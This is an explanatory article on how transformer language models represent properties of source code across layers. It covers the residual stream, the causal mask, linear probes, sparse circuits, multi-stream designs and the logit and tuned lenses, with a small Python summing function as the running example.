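# The residual stream in transformers and the depth at which program properties become readable

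## Program tokens, their vectors and the properties researchers look for

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It splits its input into short pieces called tokens and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Each layer of the network updates these vectors, which together are called the residual stream. When the input is source code, simple classifiers can read facts about the program from the vectors, such as a variable's type, the earlier line that gave the variable its value, or whether the program passes its tests. Some facts become readable after a few layers and others only in deeper layers, and researchers treat that depth as a clue to how the model computes them.

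The following Python function, which adds up the numbers in a list, will serve as the example.

```python
1  def f(xs):
2      total = 0
3      for x in xs:
4          total = total + x
5      return total
```

The name `total` occurs four times: once in line 2, twice in line 4 and once in line 5.

### From source text to vectors

A tokenizer first splits the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and merges sequences that often occur together in a large body of text. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) shows that the resulting tokens don't always match the grammar of a programming language. Python's own parser always splits `x+1` into an identifier, an operator and a number, with or without spaces. In one of the paper's examples, a model's tokenizer split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but when a space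 was added after the dot, it produced the dot and the whole word as separate tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine models tested, switched between a correct and an incorrect answer in 6.09% of the cases where a rewrite changed the tokens but not the program's behavior.

For simplicity, we assume that `total` is always the same single token. A longer name may be split into three or four tokens, so a researcher has to choose which token's vector to give to the classifier. The chosen token is called the readout position.

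The model looks up each token's embedding in the embedding matrix, a table with one row of *d* numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. The size *d* ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones; *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studies two models in which *d* is 2,048. All four occurrences of `total` start from the same row. Some models add a code for the position at this stage, but any other difference between the `total` of line 2 and the `total` of line 5 has to come from the layers.

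Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which read a text and predict how it continues. Each of the *L* layers, or blocks, has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on every position separately. Both add their output to the running vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued for the name "residual stream" and described it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets all layers exchange information. They disliked the older practice of calling these vectors embeddings at every depth, because the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens.

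The vector at position *t* after layer *l* is called a hidden state and is usually written $h_t^l$. $h_t^0$ is the embedding, and $h_t^L$ is the vector after the last block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the final step, in which one more matrix turns $h_t^L$ into a score for every vocabulary entry and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A program of 30 tokens in a model with 40 layers has 30 × 41 = 1,230 hidden states, and a given fact could be readable from any of them.

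### The properties of one occurrence

If the function runs on the list `[2, 3]`, researchers could attach at least six labels to the token `total` in line 5.

| Property | Label for `total` in line 5 |
|---|---|
| AST node type | `Name`, context `Load` |
| Type | `int` |
| Defining assignments | lines 2 and 4 |
| Role | accumulator |
| Nullability | never `None` |
| Runtime value | 5 |

A parser turns source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), whose nodes are constructs such as loops, calls and names. According to the documentation of Python's *ast* module, a `Name` node has the context `Store` where the program assigns to the variable and `Load` where it reads the variable. In line 4, the first `total` has the context `Store`, and the second has the context `Load` and sits inside a `BinOp` node, the type for operations with two operands.

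The type of `total` depends on how it is determined. The type checker mypy normally infers a variable's type from its first assignment, here `0`, which would make `total` an `int`. But according to mypy's *Type inference and type annotations* page, mypy does not infer types in functions without annotations, such as `f`. Every local variable there defaults to `Any`, which is no use as a label. A researcher can instead annotate the code, for instance with `xs: list[int]`, or run it and record the type, which is `int` for `[2, 3]` and `float` for `[2.5]`.

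Defining assignments are part of data flow, the relation between the places where a program assigns a value and the places where it uses that value. The value in line 5 comes from line 2 if `xs` is empty and from line 4 otherwise. An analysis of the program text alone has to include both lines as possible sources.

In *An Introduction to the Roles of Variables*, Sajaniemi assigns a variable's role by the succession of values it takes and how each new value depends on other variables. Eleven roles cover practically all variables in beginners' programs. In the example, `total` is what Sajaniemi calls a gatherer, more commonly an accumulator, because it collects the effect of individual values. A stepper, such as a counter, runs through a predictable sequence, and a most-recent holder keeps the latest value from a series.

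Nullability is whether a variable can hold `None`, Python's marker for a missing value. If the list contains only numbers, `total` cannot hold `None`, since even an empty list leaves it at 0. If line 2 were `total = None` instead, it could.

The runtime value in line 5 is 5. The second `total` in line 4 has the value 0 on the first pass through the loop and 2 on the second, but it appears only once in the text, and the model has one vector for it at each layer. Anyone predicting the value at that token must therefore specify which pass they mean.

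### What the causal mask rules out

Attention in a decoder-only model works in one direction. The vector at position *t* can take in information from positions 1 to *t* and from none after them. Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, write this restriction, the causal mask, as a matrix that the model adds to its attention scores. For three tokens it is

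$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & -\infty & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & -\infty \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where row *t* belongs to the token that takes information in and column *j* to the token that supplies it. The softmax turns a score of minus infinity into a weight of zero. The mask exists because the model learns by predicting each token from those before it, and access to later tokens would hand it the answer.

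At every layer *l*, the vector $h_t^l$ depends only on tokens 1 to *t* and the model's weights. The embedding at position *t* depends only on token *t*. Attention then combines vectors from positions up to *t*, none of which depends on later tokens, and the feed-forward part treats each position independently, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) note in *Formulation*. The same argument applies at each subsequent layer. If two texts begin in the same way, their vectors for the shared beginning are therefore identical "by construction", as *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) puts it.

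Now compare three versions of line 4:

- `total = total + x`, which makes `total` an accumulator
- `total = total + 1`, which makes it a stepper that counts the elements
- `total = x`, which makes it a most-recent holder

The three programs are identical up to and including the first `total` of the line, and the expression that reveals the role comes later. The vectors at that token are therefore the same at every layer, so no classifier can tell the three roles apart there. The second `total` is still too early to separate the accumulator from the counter, because those two versions differ only in the last token of the line. The `total` in line 5 comes after the whole update, so it is a much better place to look for the role.

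A classifier may still score well at the first `total`. The name, the zero in line 2 and the loop in line 3 all suggest an accumulator, which is what follows in most real code that begins like this. Training on next-token prediction favours vectors that encode such likely continuations. But the classifier would then be relying on a prediction from the preceding text, and it should fail on programs where the line continues in an unusual way.

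Prompt order also matters for runtime values. If the call `f([2, 3])` appears only after the function, the vectors at the function's tokens cannot depend on those numbers. An experimenter has to put the input before the function or read from a later token.

Encoder models such as BERT have no causal mask, so their vector for the first `total` can reflect the rest of the line. Decoder-only models can use this later context if they are given the same text twice, because every token of the second copy has the complete first copy before it. Kukić and colleagues tried this on tasks that label single words in English text, such as names and events. After fine-tuning with four repetitions, the decoder-only model Mistral-7B reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 83.8, compared with 78.5 for the encoder RoBERTa.

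### Tokens, pairs of tokens and whole programs

Node type and runtime value belong to a single occurrence of a name, while a role belongs to the variable, so all four occurrences of `total` share the same role. Types and nullability can belong to either, depending on the tool. A defining assignment connects two places in the text. To predict it, a researcher needs either the vectors of both tokens or an equivalent question about one of them.

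Other properties, such as whether a program parses or passes its tests, belong to the program as a whole and have no natural token position. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe two common choices: the vector of the last token, which is computed with access to everything before it, or the average over all tokens of the model's response. Correctness also depends on the task, which is outside the code. The function `f` is correct if the task asks for a sum and wrong if it asks for a product. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the task is to add the odd values at even positions of a list, but a model's solution loops through the odd positions, which could be correct for a different task.

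Silva and colleagues had a harder case, because they studied coding agents, which edit a large codebase over dozens of steps. They defined four yes-or-no properties of the code:

- it parses or compiles
- it passes the test suite
- it fails fewer tests than at the start of the task
- it fails a test that passed at the start

After each edit, the researchers evaluated the code and used the result to label every token the agent generated until the next edit. A word in the agent's English reasoning can therefore be labeled "passes the test suite", even though the label describes files the agent has only partly seen.

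### What "linearly readable" means

A hidden state is a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Choose a direction *w* in that space and a threshold τ. The score of a hidden state *h* is the dot product

$$w \cdot h = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_dh_d$$

which measures how far the point lies along the direction. If the score exceeds τ, the prediction is "yes", otherwise "no". The points with a score of exactly τ form a flat boundary, a hyperplane, with the two predictions on either side. One simple candidate for *w*, which Ribeiro and colleagues use, is the average vector of the "yes" examples minus the average vector of the "no" examples. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the directions of successful linear classifiers as approximately such differences. Where a property has several values, as node types do, each value gets its own direction and the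 highest score wins. For a number, the score, plus a constant, can itself be the estimate.

A property is linearly readable at a given layer and position if a direction and threshold fitted on some programs can predict it on others better than simple baselines do. This is weaker than the definition in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which requires that a hyperplane separate the two classes, because real classes usually overlap. For example, Silva and colleagues' best AUC for predicting whether code passes its tests was 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

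How well a linear classifier can read a property from a model can depend on how the property is defined. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers reached 62–75% accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Colour is an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which no single threshold on a weighted sum of the two can compute. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a specific model, location, definition of the feature and dataset. For code, "assigned in line 4" and "assigned in the previous line" may likewise give different results, even where both are true of the same token.

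Information can be present even when a linear test fails to find it. Suppose a model stored the value of `total` as a position along a single line. A linear test could detect whether `total` is greater than 3, but not whether it is even, because even and odd numbers alternate along the line and one threshold cannot separate them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use that circle to calculate with days. No single direction puts the seven days in order, since Sunday is next to Monday. A nonlinear classifier can detect many such encodings, and a score well above the linear classifier's is a sign that they are present.

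A successful test also doesn't show that the model uses what the classifier reads. If a vector stores the word `total` so that the model can repeat it later, a classifier can use that vector to predict properties that tend to go with the word, such as the type `int`, even if no layer ever uses the type. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network. Park and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues review, show that under suitable conditions the same geometry can be used both to measure a concept and to change it, but their proofs cover only the last layer. Silva and colleagues found their strongest signals in the middle layers, where only an experiment that changes the vector and observes the output can show whether the model uses the property.

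## How attention and feed-forward layers write to the residual stream

Each block updates the vector at position *t* twice, first with the output of its attention part and then with the output of its feed-forward part:

$$\tilde h_t^{\,l} = h_t^{l-1} + a_t^l \qquad\qquad h_t^l = \tilde h_t^{\,l} + f_t^l$$

The attention part computes $a_t^l$ from the vectors $h_1^{l-1}$ to $h_t^{l-1}$, and the feed-forward part computes $f_t^l$ from $\tilde h_t^{\,l}$ alone. Both work on a normalized copy of their input and leave the stream itself unnormalized. Engineers call this pre-normalization, and *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes it as the dominant design. Substituting each equation into the next gives

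$$h_t^L = h_t^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_t^l + f_t^l\right)$$

In a model with 40 blocks, the final vector is the unweighted sum of the embedding and the 80 attention and feed-forward outputs.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states, and its score splits up in the same way. If *w* is the probe's direction, then $w \cdot h_t^L$ is $w \cdot h_t^0$ plus the dot products of *w* with each attention and feed-forward output. A researcher with a direction for "this variable is an `int`" can calculate how much each layer contributed to the score. But the terms aren't independent. Block 20 computes its output from the sum of everything before it, so removing block 3's output would usually change block 20's output too.

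### Normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the average of a vector's *d* entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. RMSNorm, a common simpler version, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division can be merged into the next weight matrices, which leaves one scaling factor per token.

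Because of that factor, a component of size 3 in a vector of length 10 has the same effect on the next layer as a component of size 6 in a vector of length 20. Hidden states usually grow with depth, so an output of fixed size has less effect in later layers. A probe trained on unnormalized hidden states can also use the vector's length, but the next layer cannot.

### What attention copies, and from where

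The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel and add their outputs to the stream. Write $x_j$ for the normalized vector at position *j*. A head gives every source position *j* up to *t* the score

$$s_{tj} = (W_Q x_t) \cdot (W_K x_j)$$

The vector $W_Q x_t$ is the query and $W_K x_j$ the key. Most models also divide the score by a constant. A softmax turns the scores into weights $A_{tj}$ that add up to 1, and the head's output is

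$$\sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The query and key matrices (QK) determine which positions an attention head reads from. The value and output matrices (OV) determine what it copies from them and in which directions it writes the result. $W_V$ typically reduces the source vector to 64 or 128 numbers, so one head can copy only a small part of what the vector contains.

Once the attention weights are fixed, what a head copies from a source token does not depend on the destination token. This causes errors that Elhage and colleagues found in small models. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

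In the example function, suppose the model needs the type of `total` in line 5. The best clue is the `0` in line 2. A head could easily attend to the earlier `total` in line 2, since it is the same token, but that token comes before the `0`, so the causal mask keeps the `0` out of its vector. Two heads can solve this together. The first copies the name `total` into the vector of `0`. In a later block, a head at line 5 attends to the vector of `0` because it contains this name, and copies the information "integer". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head changes the keys of the second. By this route, the type cannot reach line 5 before the second block. Induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it, rely on the same arrangement.

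Without attention, the final vector at `total` would depend only on that token and perhaps its position, because the rest of the block treats each position separately. Elhage and colleagues note that a model with no layers can at best learn how often one token follows another.

### What feed-forward layers add

A feed-forward layer consists of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. Leaving out constants, its output is

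$$f = \sum_k \varphi(r_k \cdot x)\, o_k$$

Neuron *k* measures the input along the direction $r_k$, applies a nonlinear function φ to the result, and writes $o_k$, multiplied by φ's output, to the residual stream. A simple choice for φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

With its attention weights held fixed, a head can only copy and add. A neuron can combine two facts about the same token. Suppose the stream contains two facts *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1. The neuron ReLU(*p* + *q* − 1) outputs 1 only if both are true. Once the layer has written this output to the stream, the exclusive-or of the two facts becomes a weighted sum:

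$$p + q - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$$

A linear probe can read the exclusive-or after the layer but not before it. In the Othello model, a piece's color is this kind of exclusive-or, so one more nonlinear step could have made it linearly readable.

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Of the model's parts, Elhage and colleagues understood these layers least, because few neurons responded to anything the researchers could name.

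### Shared space and deletion

Heads and neurons can avoid affecting each other by using different subspaces of the stream, meaning different sets of directions. Rotating the whole space, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. The individual coordinates of a hidden state therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead.

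The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that use it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. According to the superposition hypothesis, models can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular.

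Three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors 120° apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, probes along the three directions give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a threshold of 0 classifies all three features correctly. If the first two are present, the probes give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the threshold still works. If all three are present, the vectors sum to zero, the same result as when none are present. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. A probe's score for one property can therefore shift because of another.

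Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum, but a later layer can cancel it by writing the opposite vector. If *w* has length 1 and the stream contains *c* times *w*, the later layer reads *c* and writes −*c* times *w*. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some neurons that write almost exactly the opposite of the direction they read, and in some heads that attend mainly to their own position and reverse part of what they find there. A property can therefore be readable after layer 10 but no longer readable after layer 20. It may still exist at another token if a head copied it there before the cancellation.

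### An example: bracket depth

The code fragment `f(g(x)` has six tokens. Suppose the embedding writes +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing bracket and 0 for anything else. The nesting depth at each token is the sum of these numbers up to that token. Attention cannot compute this sum directly, because its weights always add up to 1. If a head's query is zero, all its attention scores are equal, so at position *t* it gives every position up to *t* the weight 1/*t* and outputs *m*, the average of the numbers so far.

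| Token | `f` | `(` | `g` | `(` | `x` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position *t* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Score | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Running mean *m* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| *t* + 10*m* | 1 | 7 | 6.3 | 9 | 9 | 7.7 |

Positions 2 and 4 have the same mean but different depths, so the mean alone is not enough to compute the depth. A linear function of the position *t* and the mean *m* also fails. Suppose the depth were *a* + *bt* + *cm*. Fitting positions 2 and 4 gives *b* = 0.5, and fitting positions 1 and 2 then gives *a* = −0.5 and *c* = 1. At position 6, the formula gives 2.67, but the depth is 1.

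The correct formula is *t* times *m*, so a later nonlinear layer has to multiply the two. A feed-forward layer can do this approximately, because a product is a difference of squares,

$$tm = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(t+m)^2 - (t-m)^2\right]$$

and a group of neurons can approximate a square. Depth then becomes linearly readable.

Yet a probe might seem to find depth even before the multiplication. The rule *t* + 10*m* > 8.5 picks out exactly positions 4 and 5, the two tokens at depth 2. It fails on almost anything longer, because *t* alone exceeds 8.5 from position 9 on, so the rule assigns depth 2 to every token of ordinary code after that point. It also fails on an expression that starts with a bracket, where the first token scores 11 at depth 1. Such accidental fits are even easier with real hidden states. If six vectors with 2,048 entries are linearly independent, some linear rule fits any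 labels assigned to them.

### Three circuits in models trained on Python

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a trained model counts brackets by averaging. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few of the stream's coordinates, which the paper calls channels, and many channels acquire a clear meaning.

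The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could still do it with all others fixed at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary (dense) models with the same training loss. They then worked out three of the circuits by hand.

| Choice | What the model writes first | What uses it |
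|---|---|---|
| Close a string with `'` or `"` | The feed-forward part of layer 0 marks the opening quote in two channels, one for "quote" and one for its type | A head in layer 10 finds the first channel through its key and copies the second to the last token |
| Close a list with `]` or `]]` | The embedding marks each `[`, and a head in layer 2 writes the average of these marks | A head in layer 4 takes the average as its query and writes "nested" if it is high enough |
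| Continue a variable with `.add` or `+=` | A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to `set()` or `""` | A head in layer 6 matches the name and copies the type to the last token |

The paper numbers layers from 0. The circuits come from two different models, so layer 4 in one row isn't comparable with layer 4 in another.

In the first circuit, the quote type is readable at the opening quote from the start, because single and double quotes are different tokens. It reaches the last token only through the head in layer 10. A probe on the last token would therefore not detect the quote type until layer 10, even though layer 0 had already computed it at the opening quote. The depth at which a property becomes readable depends on the token as well as the property.

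The bracket circuit counts only opening brackets, and it has no step that multiplies the average by the position. Instead, the head in layer 4 applies a threshold using an attention sink, a fixed extra term in the softmax that absorbs the attention unless another score is high enough. This works on short lists, but two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens and only 0.02 among 100, which is less than the 0.1 of a flat list with 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists with a single bracket, and it did. They could also make it close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

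The third circuit uses the two steps described above for `total`. A probe at `set()` could therefore read the variable's name, even though that token doesn't contain it.

These circuits are stronger evidence than a probe's score because removing their components badly damaged performance on the tasks, and the components alone were enough to perform them. The descriptions are simplified, and the one for the bracket circuit leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. The researchers also chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple.

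It is less certain that larger, dense models work in the same way. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense models. The best evidence for a connection between the two comes from an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with linear maps to and from a dense four-layer model. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and transferred the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

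### Designs without a single stream

Some recent models do not keep a single running vector. Hyper-connections keep *n* vectors for each token, stacked as the rows of a matrix *X*. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), a report on models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, gives the update as

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ combines the streams into one input of the usual size for the layer $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the output over the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. The model recomputes all three matrices for each token. Both DeepSeek-V4 models have four streams, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, and so does *Motif 3* (2026).

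DeepSeek-AI found that training often became unstable if $B_l$ could be any matrix. *mHC* (2025) solves this by allowing only matrices that have no negative entries and whose rows and columns each add up to 1. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so the mixing cannot amplify the streams however many layers there are.

Each stream is still a weighted sum of the embedding and the layers' outputs, but the weights now differ between tokens and between streams. Because the columns of $B_l$ add up to 1, mixing the streams does not change their total. Only a layer's write changes the total, which makes it the closest equivalent of the ordinary residual stream. However, the layers read the combination $A_l X_l$, not the total. A researcher could reasonably train a probe on one stream, on all four concatenated, on their total, or on the layer's input, and the depth at which a property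 becomes readable might depend on that choice.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested how interchangeable the streams are. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero and then restored one of them. When streams 0 and 2 were zeroed, restoring either one undid most of the damage to the model's predictions (81% and 75%). When streams 1 and 3 were zeroed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage but restoring stream 1 undid only 67%, although their contents were relatively similar. Probes could therefore do equally well on two streams that affect the model's predictions to different degrees.

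The Kimi Team's attention residuals depart further from the single stream. The input to layer *l*, where attention and feed-forward parts count as separate layers, is

$$h_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, v_i$$

Here $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ is the output of layer *i*. The weights $\alpha_{i \to l}$ depend on the token and come from a softmax, so they add up to 1. Each layer gets its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of reading a running vector, so something written by layer 3 can be nearly absent from the input of layer 20 and return in the input of layer 30. A drop in a probe's score would therefore not show that the model had deleted the information.

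Large models use a less resource-intensive version, which adds outputs as usual within groups of layers and applies the softmax only across groups. The Kimi Team's 48-billion-parameter model has nine groups plus the embedding. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), each group covers four transformer blocks.

The weights $\alpha_{i \to l}$ do not always show which sources of information matter most to a model's answer. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had to look up values in short lists. In the feed-forward layers, the current group received 60% of the weight on average and the embedding 23%. But cutting off the embedding lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for the current group.

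## How a token's vector changes from the embedding to the last layer

In line 5 of the example, `return total`, the vector at `total` starts as a row of the embedding matrix. After the last block, the model uses the updated vector to predict the next token, probably a line break. If the model computes anything about the variable's type or value at this position, it does so between these two points.

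In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that a token's vector changes in four stages. The model first joins word pieces and adds local context, then builds up features, then converts them into candidates for the next token, and finally sharpens the prediction. They based this on an experiment in which they deleted single layers of GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped neighboring ones. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy, but interfering with the first layer was catastrophic. In the middle layers, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so their exact order seems to matter little. Lad and colleagues warn that the stages overlap and that their figures are averages over many tokens, so the vectors for a bracket and a variable name may well develop differently.

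### Early layers: joining the pieces of a name

Suppose a tokenizer splits `subtotal` into `sub` and `total`, and `grandtotal` into `grand` and `total`. At layer 0, the two `total` vectors are identical, so the model has to bring in information about the first piece from the previous position.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this step in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks. They split English words that are normally one token into two pieces. Near the end of the model, they compared the last piece's vector with the intact word's vector using cosine similarity (the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so 1 means the same direction). The similarity was 0.91 for `po` + `or` and `poor`, but only 0.48 for `err` + `or` and `error`.

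They then copied parts of successful runs into failed ones, a method called activation patching. When the two words shared their last piece, as here, copying the second block's attention output closed 53% of the gap to the successful word. When they shared their first piece, like `folder` and `food`, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the same block's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries the first piece over, and the feed-forward part combines it with the second.

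Words split into two pieces were mostly complete after the third block, and words split into six pieces after the seventh. Completing a word took 1–5 layers in models with rotary position encoding (RoPE) and 5–10 in models with learned absolute positions. RoPE applies positions to the queries and keys inside attention, while older models add them to the embedding (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Busigin and Pinter suspect that RoPE makes it easier for an attention head to find the preceding token, but they did not test this.

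All their words also exist as single tokens, but most long identifiers don't. It is still a reasonable guess that the last token of a name is the best position to read from, and that the first few layers are too early to read much about the whole name.

Early layers also collect information from nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues found that attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in these layers. For `total` in line 5, those tokens include `return` and the end of line 4, but not the `0` in line 2 that suggests `total` is an integer.

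### The logit lens

To see when a prediction forms, researchers can apply the model's final step to an earlier hidden state. With $W_U$ for the matrix that produces the vocabulary scores, the model's actual output is

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_t^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(a_t^k + f_t^k\right)\Big)$$

The logit lens leaves out the sum, which is everything the later layers add:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_t^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_t^l)$$

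Each row of $W_U$ is a direction for one vocabulary entry, so the lens resembles a set of linear probes, one per possible next token, that need no separate training.

At `return` in line 5, the lens could show the layer at which `total` becomes the most likely next token. At `total`, it would show the line break becoming more likely. It would probably not show `int` at either token, even if a probe could read the type, because `int` is unlikely to come next.

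Lad and colleagues compared the lens's output with the final prediction at each layer. The output moved little toward the final prediction in the first half of the models, although earlier studies had found that probes for features such as place and time improve fastest there. From about the midpoint, the output approached the final prediction quickly. Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens also became common around the midpoint, and their number peaked about 85% of the way through. In the last layers, neurons that lower scores outnumbered them.

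Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that the top candidates in early layers are mostly frequent tokens, which the model later replaces using context. When a model recalls a fact and the answer has several tokens, it needs more layers to predict the first token than the rest.

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to code in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*. They had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with 32 blocks, translate snippets between seven programming languages. At every layer, they checked the ten most likely tokens against an English dictionary and the keywords of 22 programming languages.

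Neither group had much probability in the first half. From about layer 15, the probability of English words and keywords rose sharply and at first exceeded that of the correct token, then fell as the correct token became more likely. When CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, whose range operator is `..`, the middle layers gave words such as `range`, `until` and `interval`, which express the same idea but are not keywords in either language. In Llama 3.1, the correct token gained most of its probability in the last three layers, while in CodeLlama it rose more gradually.

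Kargaran and colleagues conclude that the models' shared concepts lie closest to English. The Rust example is better evidence for this than the totals, because an English dictionary is far larger than any keyword list and many keywords, such as `for` and `return`, are also English words. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also reports language-independent "concept layers" in the middle of code models.

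### The tuned lens

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2 but fails on some other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that it gives no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top candidate is often the input token in more than half the layers. At `total` in line 5, a researcher might then see `total` as the top candidate and wrongly conclude that the model predicts the same word again.

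One cause is that the later layers' outputs do not average to zero. In a two-dimensional stream without normalization, the first coordinate might be the score for `total` and the second the score for `x`. If the hidden state at `return` is (2, 3), the logit lens predicts `x`. But if the later layers add about (4, 0) to almost every vector, the final scores will be close to (6, 3), and the model will predict `total`. Another cause is that the directions that encode information change with depth, so the same information may look different at layer 10 and at the last layer.

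The tuned lens corrects for both:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_t^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_t^l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ adds the average of what the later layers would contribute, and the matrix $A_l$ maps the directions of layer *l* to those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model frozen and trained both for each layer to minimize the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. The lens's predictions were more accurate than the logit lens's and much less biased toward particular tokens. Directions that strongly affected the lens also tended to affect the model's output.

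But a lens trained to match the final answer can hide the steps before it, which is why Kargaran and colleagues chose the logit lens. In the Rust example, a tuned lens might have shown `..` where the logit lens showed `until`. With *d* = 4,096, the tuned lens's matrix $A_l$ has almost 17 million entries, so it may learn to predict `total` after `return` from clues that the model would only combine in later layers. The tuned lens shows the layer at which the right answer can first be predicted from the vector, which may come before the layer at which the model itself predicts it.

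### Longer vectors and similar layers

Hidden states grow by different amounts in different models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) measured growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analyzed. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports growth by several orders of magnitude between the embeddings and the final layers of many models.

The vector grows longer partly because each layer adds its output to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers independent random outputs of length 1. The sum of *n* such outputs has an expected squared length of *n*, so its length is about √*n*. After 25 outputs, the vector's length is about 5, and a later layer would need an output about that long to replace its content. This favors larger outputs in later layers, which lengthen the vector further.

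The same calculation shows why the vectors at neighboring layers are similar. If the next output has length 1 and is perpendicular to the sum of the first 25, the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 5/√26, or about 0.98. Even after 100 outputs in total, the similarity to the vector after 25 is still 0.5, although the 75 later outputs are perpendicular to the first 25.

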